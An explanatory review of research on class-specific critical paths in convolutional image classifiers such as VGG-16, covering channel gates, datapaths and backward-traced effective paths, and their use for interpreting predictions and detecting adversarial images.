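# Class-specific critical routing paths through convolutional networks

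## Channels, activations and what counts as a path

In research on image classifiers, a critical path is a small part of a trained network that by itself reproduces, or nearly reproduces, the network's prediction for an image. These are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers and output a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "car wheel". Since 2018, several groups have extracted critical paths from them. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, by Wang, Su and colleagues, did so for single images, and others went on to merge the paths of many images into one path per class. The groups hoped to use the paths to explain predictions and to detect images altered to fool the network. They define "path" differently, and understanding the differences requires knowing what a convolutional network consists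 of.

### From pixels to class scores

Much of this research uses VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman at Oxford described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, made up of three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, 3 by 3 by 3 in this layer. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies the 27 numbers underneath by the 27 weights, and adds the products and a constant to get one number. Sliding the filter to every position gives a grid of 224 by 224 numbers, called the filter's channel or feature map. Each number in it is the activation of one neuron. If a filter has negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right, its channel has high values wherever the image changes from dark on the left to bright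 on the right. The 64 channels are the input to the second layer, so that layer's filters are 64 deep.

All 50,176 neurons in such a channel use the same 27 weights. A connection between two neurons is a synapse, and the channel has roughly 1.35 million of them (somewhat fewer, because of the image's edges). Some papers count synapses and others count weights, so their counts for the same convolutional layer can differ greatly.

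VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks. After each block, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 window, which halves the width and height of the grids. The number of channels per layer grows from 64 in the first block to 512 in the last. In total, the thirteen layers have 4,224 channels and about 13.5 million neurons. Wang and colleagues use this difference to argue for their method, which multiplies each channel's output by a non-negative number called a control gate, so that a gate of zero switches the channel off. Their description of an image's path takes about 4,000 numbers, compared with about 13 million for an earlier method with a gate on every neuron.

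Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron has its own weight for every value in the layer before. The last has 1,000 neurons, one per class. Their values are the class scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in the version that the VGG paper used. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class has the highest score; top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. Wang and colleagues measured 70.79% top-1 and 89.99% top-5 accuracy for VGG-16 on the validation images. Top-5 accuracy is used because annotators labelled only one object in each image, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains makes the evaluation ambiguous. For example, if a network's first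 choice for a photograph of a dog on a sofa is "sofa", it is counted as wrong when the label is the dog. A critical path can preserve the network's first choice but change the other four, so top-5 accuracy can change even when top-1 accuracy doesn't.

### Why so many neurons are at zero

Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), to its weighted sum before passing the result to the next layer. Positive sums go through unchanged and negative ones become exactly zero. With random initial weights, a sum is about as likely to be negative as positive, so *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) puts the share of zeros at around 50% before training. After training, the share was 83.4% in a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 72.0% in one for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). These were fully connected networks with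 three hidden layers, and the training objective included a mild penalty on activations, which presumably caused part of the rise. The exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for VGG-16.

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) call a neuron dead when its activation is zero for the image in question. (Engineers also use the word for a neuron that is stuck at zero on every image, which is a training defect.) A dead neuron adds nothing to the next layer, because zero times any weight is zero. Khakzar and colleagues also take the zero to mean that the corresponding feature is absent from the image, which is a natural interpretation.

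The activation pattern records which neurons are active (1) and which are dead (0) for an input. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either copies its input or returns zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear function of the pixels. Glorot and colleagues describe the input as selecting a subset of neurons, on which the computation is linear. Each image's active neurons therefore already form a subnetwork, but critical-path methods look for a much smaller one. These methods also often work with channels, where the activation pattern is less useful because a channel is off only if all its neurons are dead. In the first layers of VGG-16, a channel has up to 50,176 neurons.

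### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a toy network with two neurons in its first layer, two in its second and one output:

- first layer: a1 = 3 and a2 = 2
- second layer: d = ReLU(a1 − 2·a2) = ReLU(−1) = 0 and e = ReLU(1.5·a2) = 3
- output: y = d + e = 3

The neuron d is dead for this input, and the activation pattern, in the order a1, a2, d, e, is 1, 1, 0, 1. If we set a1 and d to zero, e still gets 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the output is still 3. The set {a2, e} is therefore a path for this input, though not the only pair that gives 3. The path leaves out a1 even though it is active, so an active neuron is not always needed.

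The kept share of a path is the fraction of units it retains, so for {a2, e} it is 50%. Papers more often use the term sparsity, some for the share kept and others for the share removed. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of channels kept and report 13.51% for their paths in VGG-16. Khakzar and colleagues cite the same result as a sparsity of about 87%.

Ablation means setting chosen units to zero and measuring what changes. In the toy network, ablating e takes the output from 3 to 0, while ablating a1 leaves it at 3. One way to build a path is to use such effects to score each neuron's contribution, which is how much its activation adds to or subtracts from the output, and then keep the neurons with the highest scores. Another way is to pursue the pruning objective, which is to find the smallest set of units that can be kept without changing the network's output. In the toy network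 that set has two neurons, because one neuron can't connect the first layer to the output. The definitions don't guarantee that the two procedures will select the same neurons.

### What papers call a path

Wang and colleagues use "path" to mean a set of channels, usually several in each layer. The selected channels form a subnetwork with the same depth as the original but fewer channels.

A path can also be a set of neurons, with or without the synapses between them. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes the most relevant neurons in each layer. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) records neurons, synapses and weights for each image. In the toy network, this second kind of path would consist of a2, e, and the synapses from a2 to e and from e to y. Listing the synapses adds information, because two neurons can both belong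 to a path while the synapse between them carries nothing important. Khakzar and colleagues use "pathway" for a union of paths from input to output, which they equate with a subnetwork.

The share of channels one method keeps is hard to compare with the share of neurons another keeps. A method that keeps 6 of the 64 channels in VGG-16's first layer keeps all 301,056 neurons in those channels, including those at image positions that show only sky. A method that selects neurons one by one could keep the same number but spread them over all 64 channels.

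In the narrowest usage, a path is a single chain with exactly one neuron or channel per layer. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a path this way and notes that other methods may keep several neurons in a layer. In a convolutional layer, it selects one channel and represents it by the average of its activations, so an image's trace along a chain through a five-layer network is five numbers. One channel per layer is a reasonable analogue of one neuron per layer because convolutional layers share weights. *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences* (2021) makes the same point, describing tracing a path through a convolutional layer as selecting one of its input channels.

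A network has far more chains than units. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) also defines a path as one neuron per layer, and counts about 10^28 of them in a fully connected network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 neurons, which has only 1,536 hidden neurons. In VGG-16, choosing one channel in each convolutional layer allows 2^104 chains, or about 2 × 10^31. A set with only three channels in each of the thirteen layers still contains 3^13, or 1,594,323, chains. Evidence about a set therefore does not carry over to its chains. If a tenth of the channels is enough to reproduce a prediction, there may still be no single chain among them that comes close to doing so. The difference is hard to see in the toy network, because {a2, e} is both a set of neurons and, read in order, a chain.

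### One image or a whole class

A class path combines the individual paths, described above, of many images of one class. Qiu and colleagues take the union over all training images of the class that the network classifies correctly, so a synapse belongs to the class path if it is on the path of at least one of those images.

The union of several images' paths can grow quickly, as the toy network shows. Suppose a second image of the same class gives a1 = 4 and a2 = 0. Then d = 4, e = 0 and y = 4, and the path is {a1, d}. Each image's path contains half of the neurons, but their union contains all of them and so matches neither path.

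Xie and colleagues avoid some of this by sorting the images that the network assigns to a class into clusters with similar paths and merging paths only within a cluster. A class then has several merged paths. In their example, one cluster contains yellow cats and another contains brown cats.

A path for a class can also be found without extracting any image's path. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, score the filters of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 directly for each class, and keep 52 of the 512 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers. They keep the seven lower layers whole, reasoning that those filters respond to colours and edges that every class needs. The "ten per cent" figure therefore applies only to the last six layers. Over all thirteen, the method keeps 1,464 of 4,224 channels, or about 35%, and any two class paths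 share at least the seven lower layers by construction. Zhao and colleagues also search for their chains class by class, using many images at once.

### Measuring overlap and detection

Most of these papers compare two paths by their Jaccard similarity, the size of the sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. For {a2, e} and {a1, a2, e} it is 2/3. The score means little without the share of channels kept, because larger sets overlap more by chance. In a large network, two paths that each keep a random half of the channels score about 0.33, and two that each keep a random tenth score about 0.05.

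An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Slight changes can be enough because their effects add up over many pixels. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of VGG-16's 150,528 input numbers, with every weight 0.01 in size, then moving each number by 0.001 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the score by about 1.5, enough to overtake another class that led by 1.

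Several groups use paths to detect such images. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two normal images score 0.1 and 0.4 and two adversarial images score 0.3 and 0.9, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four normal-adversarial pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

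Explanation and detection both depend on whether the same image always gives the same path and whether each class has its own path. If a second extraction with a different setting or starting point returns a different set of channels, the first set reflects the extraction procedure at least as much as the network. A low Jaccard similarity between the cat path and the dog path is weak evidence of class-specific paths unless two separate batches of cat images give paths that are clearly more similar to each other than the cat and dog paths are.

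## Learning which channels one image needs

Wang and colleagues call their procedure Distillation Guided Routing. Distillation normally means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Here the small network is the original network with some channels switched off. Its weights stay fixed, and the procedure adjusts only the control gates, one per channel. For VGG-16, that is 4,224 gates for each image.

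### The loss and the thirty steps

Let pᵢ be the probability that the full network gives class i for an image, and qᵢ the probability it gives once the gates multiply the channels. The procedure looks for non-negative gates λₖ that minimise

loss = −Σ pᵢ · ln qᵢ + 0.05 · Σ λₖ

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second is an L1 penalty, which here is 0.05 times the sum of the gates. Neither term uses the image's true label, so if the network mistakes a dog for a sofa, the procedure finds channels that produce "sofa".

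Suppose the full network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and closing one gate changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cross-entropy rises by 0.027, from 0.802 to 0.829, but the penalty falls by 0.05. The total loss is lower, so the procedure favors closing the gate, even though the second class's probability rises by half.

All gates start at 1, which leaves the network unmodified. Wang and colleagues then take 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, so each step also carries over nine tenths of the previous one. After each step they clip the gates to the range 0 to 10. They rule out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's activations and give the later layers inputs that never occur in the original network. They allow gates above 1 so the remaining channels can make up for the missing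 ones.

The 30 steps yield 30 candidate sets of gates. Wang and colleagues discard the candidates that change the network's top prediction and keep the one with the lowest loss among the rest. If every candidate changes the prediction, they reset all gates to 1, and the image's path is then the whole network. In their illustration, a channel is critical if its final gate is above zero. They also use the 4,224 gate values themselves to describe the image, because a yes-or-no list would lose the difference between a gate of 1.2 and a gate of 0.1.

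With every gate at 1, the penalty is 0.05 × 4,224, or about 211. The cross-entropy starts at the entropy of the full network's own probabilities, which can't exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Because the penalty is so much larger, the candidate with the lowest loss will usually be the one with the smallest gates among those that keep the network's top prediction. The other 999 probabilities can change considerably.

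The settings also affect how many gates reach zero. If a channel makes no difference to the output, only the penalty moves its gate. With the usual form of momentum, the gate falls slowly at first and then by almost 0.05 per step. It is at 0.03 after 28 steps and reaches zero on the 29th. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after 25 steps, the gate would have been at 0.17, and the channel would have counted as critical under a threshold of zero despite having no effect on the output. The path therefore depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the starting value of 1, as well as on the network and the image.

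### What the gated network preserves

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the paths in VGG-16 keep an average of 13.51% of the channels, about 571. Top-1 accuracy is 70.79% with and without the gates. The selection rule guarantees this, because it accepts only gates that preserve the network's top prediction and otherwise returns the full network. Top-5 accuracy, which the rule doesn't guarantee, falls from 89.99% to 88.54%.

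If the rule returns the full network for an image, that image's kept share is 100%. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but it can't be often. They give the kept share as 13.51 ± 4.19%. If 4.19 is the standard deviation across images, then even 0.25% of images keeping the full network would by itself produce a larger spread.

They compare the method with two greedy baselines, which remove 2% of the channels at a time and stop when the network's top prediction changes. One removes the channels with the smallest weights first, and the other those with the smallest activations. Wang, Su and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* extends the comparison to AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, and to ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of several layers each.

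| Network | Kept share, gates | Kept share, baselines (weights; activations) | Top-5, full network | Top-5, gates | Top-5, baselines (weights; activations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 89.23%; 88.77% | 89.99% | 88.54% | 85.42%; 84.85% |
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 93.20%; 88.13% | 78.65% | 77.21% | 73.68%; 71.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | none; 72.32% | 92.58% | 89.14% | none; 87.32% |

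In ResNet-50, the gates are only at the output of each block, so the 12.02% is a share of those output channels. The layers inside the blocks run in full.

The gap between 13.51% and 89% is impressive, but the baselines are weak. They stop as soon as the prediction changes, after five or six rounds on average in VGG-16, whereas gradient descent can recover from a bad set of gates. The weight baseline also removes channels in the same order for every image. Neither baseline can amplify the channels it keeps, while a gate can multiply a channel by up to 10.

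That last difference affects how to interpret the 13.51%, because the accuracy figures belong to a network in which the kept channels also have new strengths. Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when the gates of the same 571 channels are set back to 1. If the prediction often changed, it would be misleading to say that a seventh of the channels reproduces it, since the rescaling would be partly responsible. Limiting the gates to between 0 and 1 would have helped to separate the effect of selecting channels from the effect of rescaling them.

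### Removing the critical channels

Keeping a path tests whether its channels are sufficient for the prediction. To test whether they are also necessary, Wang and colleagues switched off the critical channels in the original network, starting with either those with the largest gates or those with the smallest.

Removing the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. These channels are 0.13% of the total, or five or six of the 4,224. Removing all critical channels lowered accuracy to nearly zero.

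The experiment lacks a comparison with other channels. The simplest control would remove five or six channels at random, but this would probably do little damage, so it's an easy control to beat. A harder control would remove the five or six channels with the largest activations, to see whether the gates identify anything that activation size doesn't.

The control should also remove channels from the same layers as the critical ones. VGG-16 has only 64 channels in its first layer, and everything later depends on them. If the largest gates are mostly in early layers, removing them takes away close to a tenth of a layer, while removing the same number of channels from a 512-channel layer takes away about 1%.

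None of these would show that the channels are specific to the image. Showing that would require removing one image's critical channels and testing the network on another image. If removing the top channels for a car wheel hurt the prediction for a tabby cat just as much, those channels would be important to VGG-16 in general, and the method would have found them for both images.

The near-zero accuracy after removing whole paths is weaker evidence than the result for the top 1%. In the activation baseline, removing only the least active channels, about 11% of the total, changes the network's top prediction, so removing almost any 13.5% would presumably change the prediction for many images. The meaning of the selected channels is also in doubt, because Khakzar and colleagues later argued that sparse paths found by pruning, including paths that contain dead neurons, do not necessarily carry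 the important information in the image.

### Do the gates sort images by class?

Wang and colleagues next examined whether images of the same class have similar gates. For each layer, they grouped the images by their gates with two standard clustering algorithms, then compared the groups with the true classes using three scores. Homogeneity is high if each group contains images of a single class, completeness is high if all images of a class are in the same group, and the V-measure is an average of the two. All three tend to rise from the first convolutional layer to the last.

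The rise in these scores is more informative than their level, because they aren't corrected for chance. Randomly splitting 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, into 1,000 equal groups gives a homogeneity of about 0.44, even though each group contains images of almost 50 different classes. A middling score in an early layer may therefore reflect almost no grouping by class.

Even the rise is hard to attribute to the paths in particular. A trained classifier's activations already separate the classes better in later layers than in early ones. The gates depend on those activations, so one would expect them to follow the same trend. Clustering each layer's activations in the same way would have shown whether the gates add anything.

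Within a class, the gates seem to reflect how the image is composed. Clustering the full set of gates for the tench, a freshwater fish, gives one group of fish seen horizontally from the side, another of anglers squatting with their catch, and a third of images that are hard to classify, including a rotated one. For "car wheel", one group shows wheels on a car body, another shows single wheels from the front, and the hard cases include an image of a whole sports car. For "acoustic guitar", one group shows singers on a stage and another shows guitars from the front. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that one path per class may be too few.

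To check this impression, Wang and colleagues had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge the groups for 100 randomly chosen classes. Four workers compared two ways of grouping each class's images and said which gave groups that looked more consistent:

- Against the activations of VGG-16's last pooling layer, 52% preferred the gates, 22% preferred the activations and 26% saw no difference.
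- Against an earlier method, the Feedback Network, which learns a gate for every neuron, 38% preferred the channel gates, 35% preferred the other method and 27% saw no difference.

With 400 judgements per comparison, a difference of 3 points is 12 judgements and could easily be chance. The 30-point difference is not chance, but the comparison is uneven. The gates come from all thirteen convolutional layers, including early ones that respond to colour and edges, while the activations come from only one late layer. People may simply have preferred groups of photographs that looked alike. The Feedback Network's gates, which Wang and colleagues averaged over each channel, are a closer match, and the result against them was nearly a tie.

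### Detecting adversarial images from their gates

Since an adversarial image gets a different prediction from the original, its path must diverge from the original's at some depth. Wang and colleagues looked for this depth using the iterative fast gradient sign method. In a targeted attack, each of ten small steps moves every input value by 0.01 in the direction that makes a chosen wrong class more likely. In an untargeted attack, each step makes the right class less likely, and the image ends up classified as whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

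A photograph of a tabby cat was attacked with "car wheel" as the target, and the adversarial image's gates were correlated layer by layer with those of the original photograph and of 50 real car wheels. In the early layers, its gates resembled those of the original cat. In deeper layers, they became less like the cat's and more like those of the car wheels. An untargeted attack that turned the cat into a borzoi, a breed of dog, gave a similar result. With "tiger cat" as the target, the paths hardly separated, because the gates for the two kinds of cat overlap.

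The detector uses this difference. It is an ordinary classifier that takes an image's gates as input and predicts whether the image is real or adversarial. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1, 5 or 10 images from each of the 1,000 classes, along with an adversarial copy of each image. They tested it on one validation image per class and its adversarial copy. Across three types of classifier, the AUROC for VGG-16 was between 0.879 and 0.919. The best published figure they compare it with is 0.847, for a detector based on inconsistent features.

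The AUROC was 0.912 to 0.935 on ResNet-50 but only 0.722 to 0.785 on AlexNet. For VGG-16, the *Supplementary Material* also reports a larger test with all 50,000 validation images and 50 training images per class, where the scores were 0.908 to 0.929. The small test set therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the method's scores.

The choice of attack favored the detector, however. Wang and colleagues left untargeted attacks out of the detection experiment because most of them end in a class similar to the original, which makes the paths hard to tell apart. They drew the targets from a random reordering of the 1,000 classes, so that an image of a cat would rarely be given another kind of cat as its target. An attacker who would accept any misclassification would choose the very cases in which the detector is weakest.

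The detector was also trained and tested on the same attack, with the same step size and number of steps. If the input values run from 0 to 1, ten steps of 0.01 can add up to a tenth of the range, which is large for a change meant to go unnoticed. The experiment didn't test the detector against smaller changes, a different attack, or an attacker who knows about the gates. Qiu and colleagues later compared this detector with their own.

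### One set of gates for a whole class

The same approach can produce a path for a class without first finding one for each image. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, train one set of gates per class for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replace the 1,000-way prediction with a yes-or-no question, such as "is this a schooner?". The gates learn to reproduce the full network's score for the class, mapped to the range 0 to 1, again with a penalty of 0.05 on their sum.

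For each class, they train the gates for five passes over a balanced set of all the class's training images (about 1,000) and an equal number of random images from other classes. They then select the gates with the lowest loss among those with a sparsity below 0.5, which presumably means keeping less than half of the channels. This limit is much looser than the 13.51% for single images, so the subnetworks of two classes can overlap considerably by chance.

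Wang, Hu and Su plotted the 1,000 resulting sets of gates in two dimensions and found that related classes lie close together. They take this as a sign that the subnetworks reflect the meaning of the classes. For example, one group contains the robin, the goldfinch and the snowbird, and another contains the French loaf, the cheeseburger and the hot dog.

Part of the resemblance may come from how the gates are trained. Each pass uses about 1,000 random images from the 999 other classes, or roughly one per class. The gates for "tiger cat" would therefore be trained on about one tabby cat per pass, so confusing the two classes would barely raise the loss. If the subnetwork can't tell them apart, its gates would likely resemble those for "tabby cat". Training with more images from the most similar classes would show whether channels are specific to each class or only to each family of classes.

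They tested the subnetworks in two applications. The first was saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a prediction. They computed the maps on the class's subnetwork instead of the full network and checked how well the highlighted area located the object. The localization error fell in 16 of 18 combinations of network and saliency method. On ResNet-50, it fell from 49.20% to 41.64% for plain gradients, but rose from 42.63% to 45.14% for the widely used Grad-CAM and from 47.26% to 50.32% for Deconv.

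The other application was detecting adversarial images. An existing detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the typical features of the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary. Wang, Hu and Su computed the features with the class-specific subnetworks instead. This improved the AUROC in 9 of 12 cases, covering four attacks on each of three datasets of small images. Many of the differences are tiny, since the original detector already scored above 99% in several cases. The largest gain was for one attack on CIFAR-100, from 91.65% to 94.41%.

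A harder test is to train the detector on one attack and use it on the other three. The subnetworks did better in seven of nine cases on this test. For the DeepFool attack, the AUROC rose from 72.20% to 78.75% on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, but fell from 81.95% to 77.80% on CIFAR-100. The class-specific gates seem to help more often than not, but they may not help on a new dataset.

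Wang, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks*, combined the two lines of work. They define a critical subnetwork as a group of channels across layers whose removal severely damages performance, and propose two detectors, one based on the individual image's subnetwork and one on the class's. *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle* also trains the weights, so that a sparse network classifies some classes accurately and gives uncertain predictions for all others. Because this training creates the class-specific parts, it doesn't show whether an ordinary network already has them.

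### Datapaths: choosing a subset of feature maps

Another group at Tsinghua University, sharing one author with the gate papers, arrived at a similar method. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a visual tool for a team that had won two competitions in attacking image classifiers. The team wanted to know why a given adversarial image fools a network. They usually looked at the most active neurons, but these can mislead. For example, when ResNet-101 (a 101-layer relative of ResNet-50) processed a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, its most active channel was one that detects balls.

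Liu and colleagues therefore look for what they call a datapath, the smallest set of neurons that preserves the prediction, with the connections between them. With p(x) as the network's prediction for image x and p(x; S) as its prediction with only the set S, they minimise

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ · |S|²

where |S| is the size of the set and λ sets how much size matters. This is the pruning objective in the form of a subset selection problem, and finding the exact solution is infeasible for millions of neurons. They simplify it in three steps.

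The first simplification is to select whole feature maps instead of neurons, separately for each layer, with all other layers intact. The datapath is the union of these selections. This makes the problem much smaller, but each layer's selection is only guaranteed to preserve the prediction when the rest of the network is complete. All the selections together may not preserve it.

Next, a control gate z between 0 and 1 replaces the yes-or-no choice for each channel. The gate can weaken a channel but not amplify it, which avoids the rescaling problem of Distillation Guided Routing.

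Finally, they use a linear approximation to avoid repeated gradient calculations. They estimate the effect of removing a map by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the prediction with respect to them, then summing over the map to get its contribution, c. The estimated change in the prediction is the sum of (1 − z) · c over the layer's maps. One gradient calculation gives all the contributions, and a standard optimiser finds the z values.

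Suppose a layer has four maps with contributions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.05. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 divided by the square of the number of maps, which is 0.00625 here. Solving their final formula as printed gives z values of about 1, 0.91, 0.15 and 0. This keeps the two strong maps almost entirely and removes the one that works against the prediction.

In this final formula, z is proportional to the contribution, clipped to between 0 and 1. The method therefore ranks a layer's maps by their contributions, and the optimisation adds only the weights. Although Liu and colleagues start from the pruning objective, their fast method amounts to scoring channels by contribution.

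For the sheepdog, the method selected maps that respond to a dog's head and ears and left out those that respond to the ball. It also selected one that responds to white stripes with dark edges. This was puzzling at first, but more photographs showed that Shetland sheepdogs often have a white stripe between their eyes.

To extend the method to a group of images, Liu and colleagues add up the images' squared errors and look for one set of maps for the whole group. Unlike the union of the images' paths that Qiu and colleagues use, this shared set is penalized for its size only once and includes a map only if that map reduces the total error enough. For a single photograph of a panda's face, the most important maps detected faces, eyes and ears. For a group that also included whole pandas, the most important maps included one for the black-and-white body.

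Later methods also extract parts of a trained network for one image or one class. *SPADE* prunes the network for a single sample before applying other interpretation tools. *Extracting Local Reasoning Chains of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao et al., 2022) keeps the filters and layers that matter for samples of one class, including in vision transformers, which aren't convolutional.

### Where normal and adversarial datapaths part

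On the 1,000 images of the competition dataset, ResNet-101 correctly classified 96.3% of the normal images but only 0.9% of the adversarial ones. In the main case study, an expert from the attack team examined a panda image that the network classified as a guenon, a kind of monkey. The expert compared activations along the datapaths of two groups, eleven normal panda images and their adversarial versions. The similarity was almost 1 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and fell to about 0 towards the output.

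In the layer where the sharp drop occurs, the map with the largest difference detects black patches that look like a panda's ear. It responded to the normal images but not to the adversarial ones. In the next layer, a map that detects panda faces did the same. But a map that detects monkey faces responded to the top right corner of the adversarial image, where a dark strip lies between two bright ones, as on a guenon's face.

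The same image fooled VGG-16 differently. The network classified the panda as a beagle with a score of 0.46, apparently because a map for black noses responded to the panda's black ear. A second expert from the team examined this case. He found no clear point where the panda's datapath joined the beagles' and had to rely on his own knowledge to choose the layer to inspect.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also titled *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a problem with comparing datapaths this way. Several maps in a network can detect nearly the same feature, so an image may have several equally good datapaths. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they extracted two datapaths for the same photograph of a deer. Each contained a different map that detects deer heads. Two images could thus appear to use different channels only because the method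 happened to choose different duplicates.

Their remedy is to extract the datapaths one at a time, for example starting with the adversarial image, and to penalise each for differing from the earlier ones. They also optimise all layers together by gradient descent, as Wang and colleagues do, and penalise the size of the set instead of its square. The penalty on differences makes accidental ones less likely, but it also creates some of the similarity. If the datapaths of the panda and its adversarial copy agree in the early layers, the penalty is part of the reason. Any difference that remains is stronger evidence than before, because it appears despite the penalty.

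Using the new method, the expert who had examined the ResNet-101 panda traced its misclassification further back, to an early map that detects black-and-white edges. This map failed to respond to the outline of the ear, and later maps then missed the ear. The adversarial changes had also produced something like an eye in the top right corner, which together with the strips resembled a monkey's face. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at activations. One could test it by restoring the edge map's original activations and checking whether the network classifies the image as a panda again.

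Cao and colleagues tested quantitatively whether adversarial datapaths generally behave like the panda's. They checked whether an adversarial image's datapath moves steadily away from the original image's and towards a wrong-class image's. They counted the pattern as present only if this relative shift increased in each of the last eight layers and was greatest in the last one. For each adversarial image, they ranked 20 normal images from the wrong class by the similarity of their datapaths and counted how often the pattern appeared among the closest ones.

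On 100 classes, the constrained method found the pattern for the closest image in 4.2% of cases, against 1.1% for Distillation Guided Routing. Among the five closest images, it found 0.209 patterns on average, against 0.123. The criterion is strict, and the constrained method did better in almost every comparison. But the large majority of adversarial images did not show the clean separation and merging seen in the panda example.

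## Tracing a prediction backwards and merging the traces of a class

Wang and colleagues' control gates and Cao and colleagues' datapaths both come from gradient descent, so they depend on its starting point and number of steps. Qiu and colleagues compute a path without an optimiser, working back from the output layer to the pixels using the values the network produces when it classifies the image. Their "effective path" contains the neurons, synapses and weights that supply most of the predicted class's score.

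### The backward rule

The path begins at the output neuron for the predicted class. That neuron's value is a sum of products, each the activation of a neuron in the previous layer times the weight of the synapse connecting the two. Qiu and colleagues rank the products from largest to smallest and keep the fewest whose sum reaches a chosen fraction θ of the value. Each kept product adds its synapse and its neuron in the previous layer to the path. They repeat this step from each added neuron until they reach the input.

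Suppose the products are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 10. With θ = 0.5 the sum has to reach 5, so the largest product is enough. With θ = 0.9 it has to reach 9, and the two largest give only 8, so the rule keeps three. Even θ = 1, the strictest setting, doesn't return the whole network. The rule still keeps three products, because 5, 3 and 2 add up to 10 and the other two cancel.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, presents hardware that extracts such paths quickly. In its example, a neuron has the value 0.46 and θ is 0.6, so the kept products must add up to at least 0.276. The rule keeps two inputs, with activations of 1.0 and 0.1, whose products add up to 0.3. It keeps the input with the activation of 0.1 because it ranks inputs by their products, not their activations.

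In the toy network from the first section, the output y = 3 is the sum of d = 0 and e = 3, so the rule keeps e. The only product that contributes to e is 1.5 × 2, which comes from a2. The path is therefore {a2, e}, with the synapses from a2 to e and from e to y, for any value of θ. The pruning objective allows the same pair of neurons, but the rule doesn't require testing any subsets.

The effective path can't contain a dead neuron, because the neuron's product is zero and doesn't help the sum reach its target. For the same reason, it can't contain a synapse whose product is negative, even if that synapse has a large effect on the output. In the toy network, d is dead only because of its synapse from a2, which has a weight of −2. Without that synapse, d would be 3 and the output would be 6, yet the path leaves the synapse out. In a classifier, the path would also leave out a negative weight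 that suppresses "tiger cat", even though that weight may be why the network predicts "tabby cat".

### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

In a convolutional layer, a neuron receives input only from a small patch. In the last block of VGG-16, the patch is 3 by 3 positions across 512 channels, which gives 4,608 products, and the rule keeps the smallest set of products that reaches the target. The next neuron in the same channel applies the same weights to slightly different inputs, so it may keep different ones. Each channel in that block has 196 neurons, and a weight is on the path if any of them keeps it. A path with a small share of the synapses can therefore include a much larger share of the weights.

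The rule needs little change for pooling layers. A max-pooling neuron copies the largest of its four inputs, so the path continues to that input alone. ResNet-50's final pooling layer averages each channel over 49 positions. Each position has the same weight of 1/49, so the rule keeps the most active ones.

ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Each value after the addition is the sum of two numbers, one from the block and one from the skip connection. The rule can rank these like any two products. If the block contributes 6 and the skip connection 4, θ = 0.5 keeps only the block's part, while θ = 0.9 keeps both. If the block contributes 4 and the skip connection 6, a path with θ = 0.5 skips all the block's layers at that position.

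The products have to stay in memory until the network has made its prediction. Gan and colleagues put the extra memory at 9 to 420 times the normal amount. In software, extraction added an overhead of 15.4 times the classification itself on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50. They offer variants with less overhead, which compare each product with a fixed threshold instead of ranking them, or extract only the last few layers.

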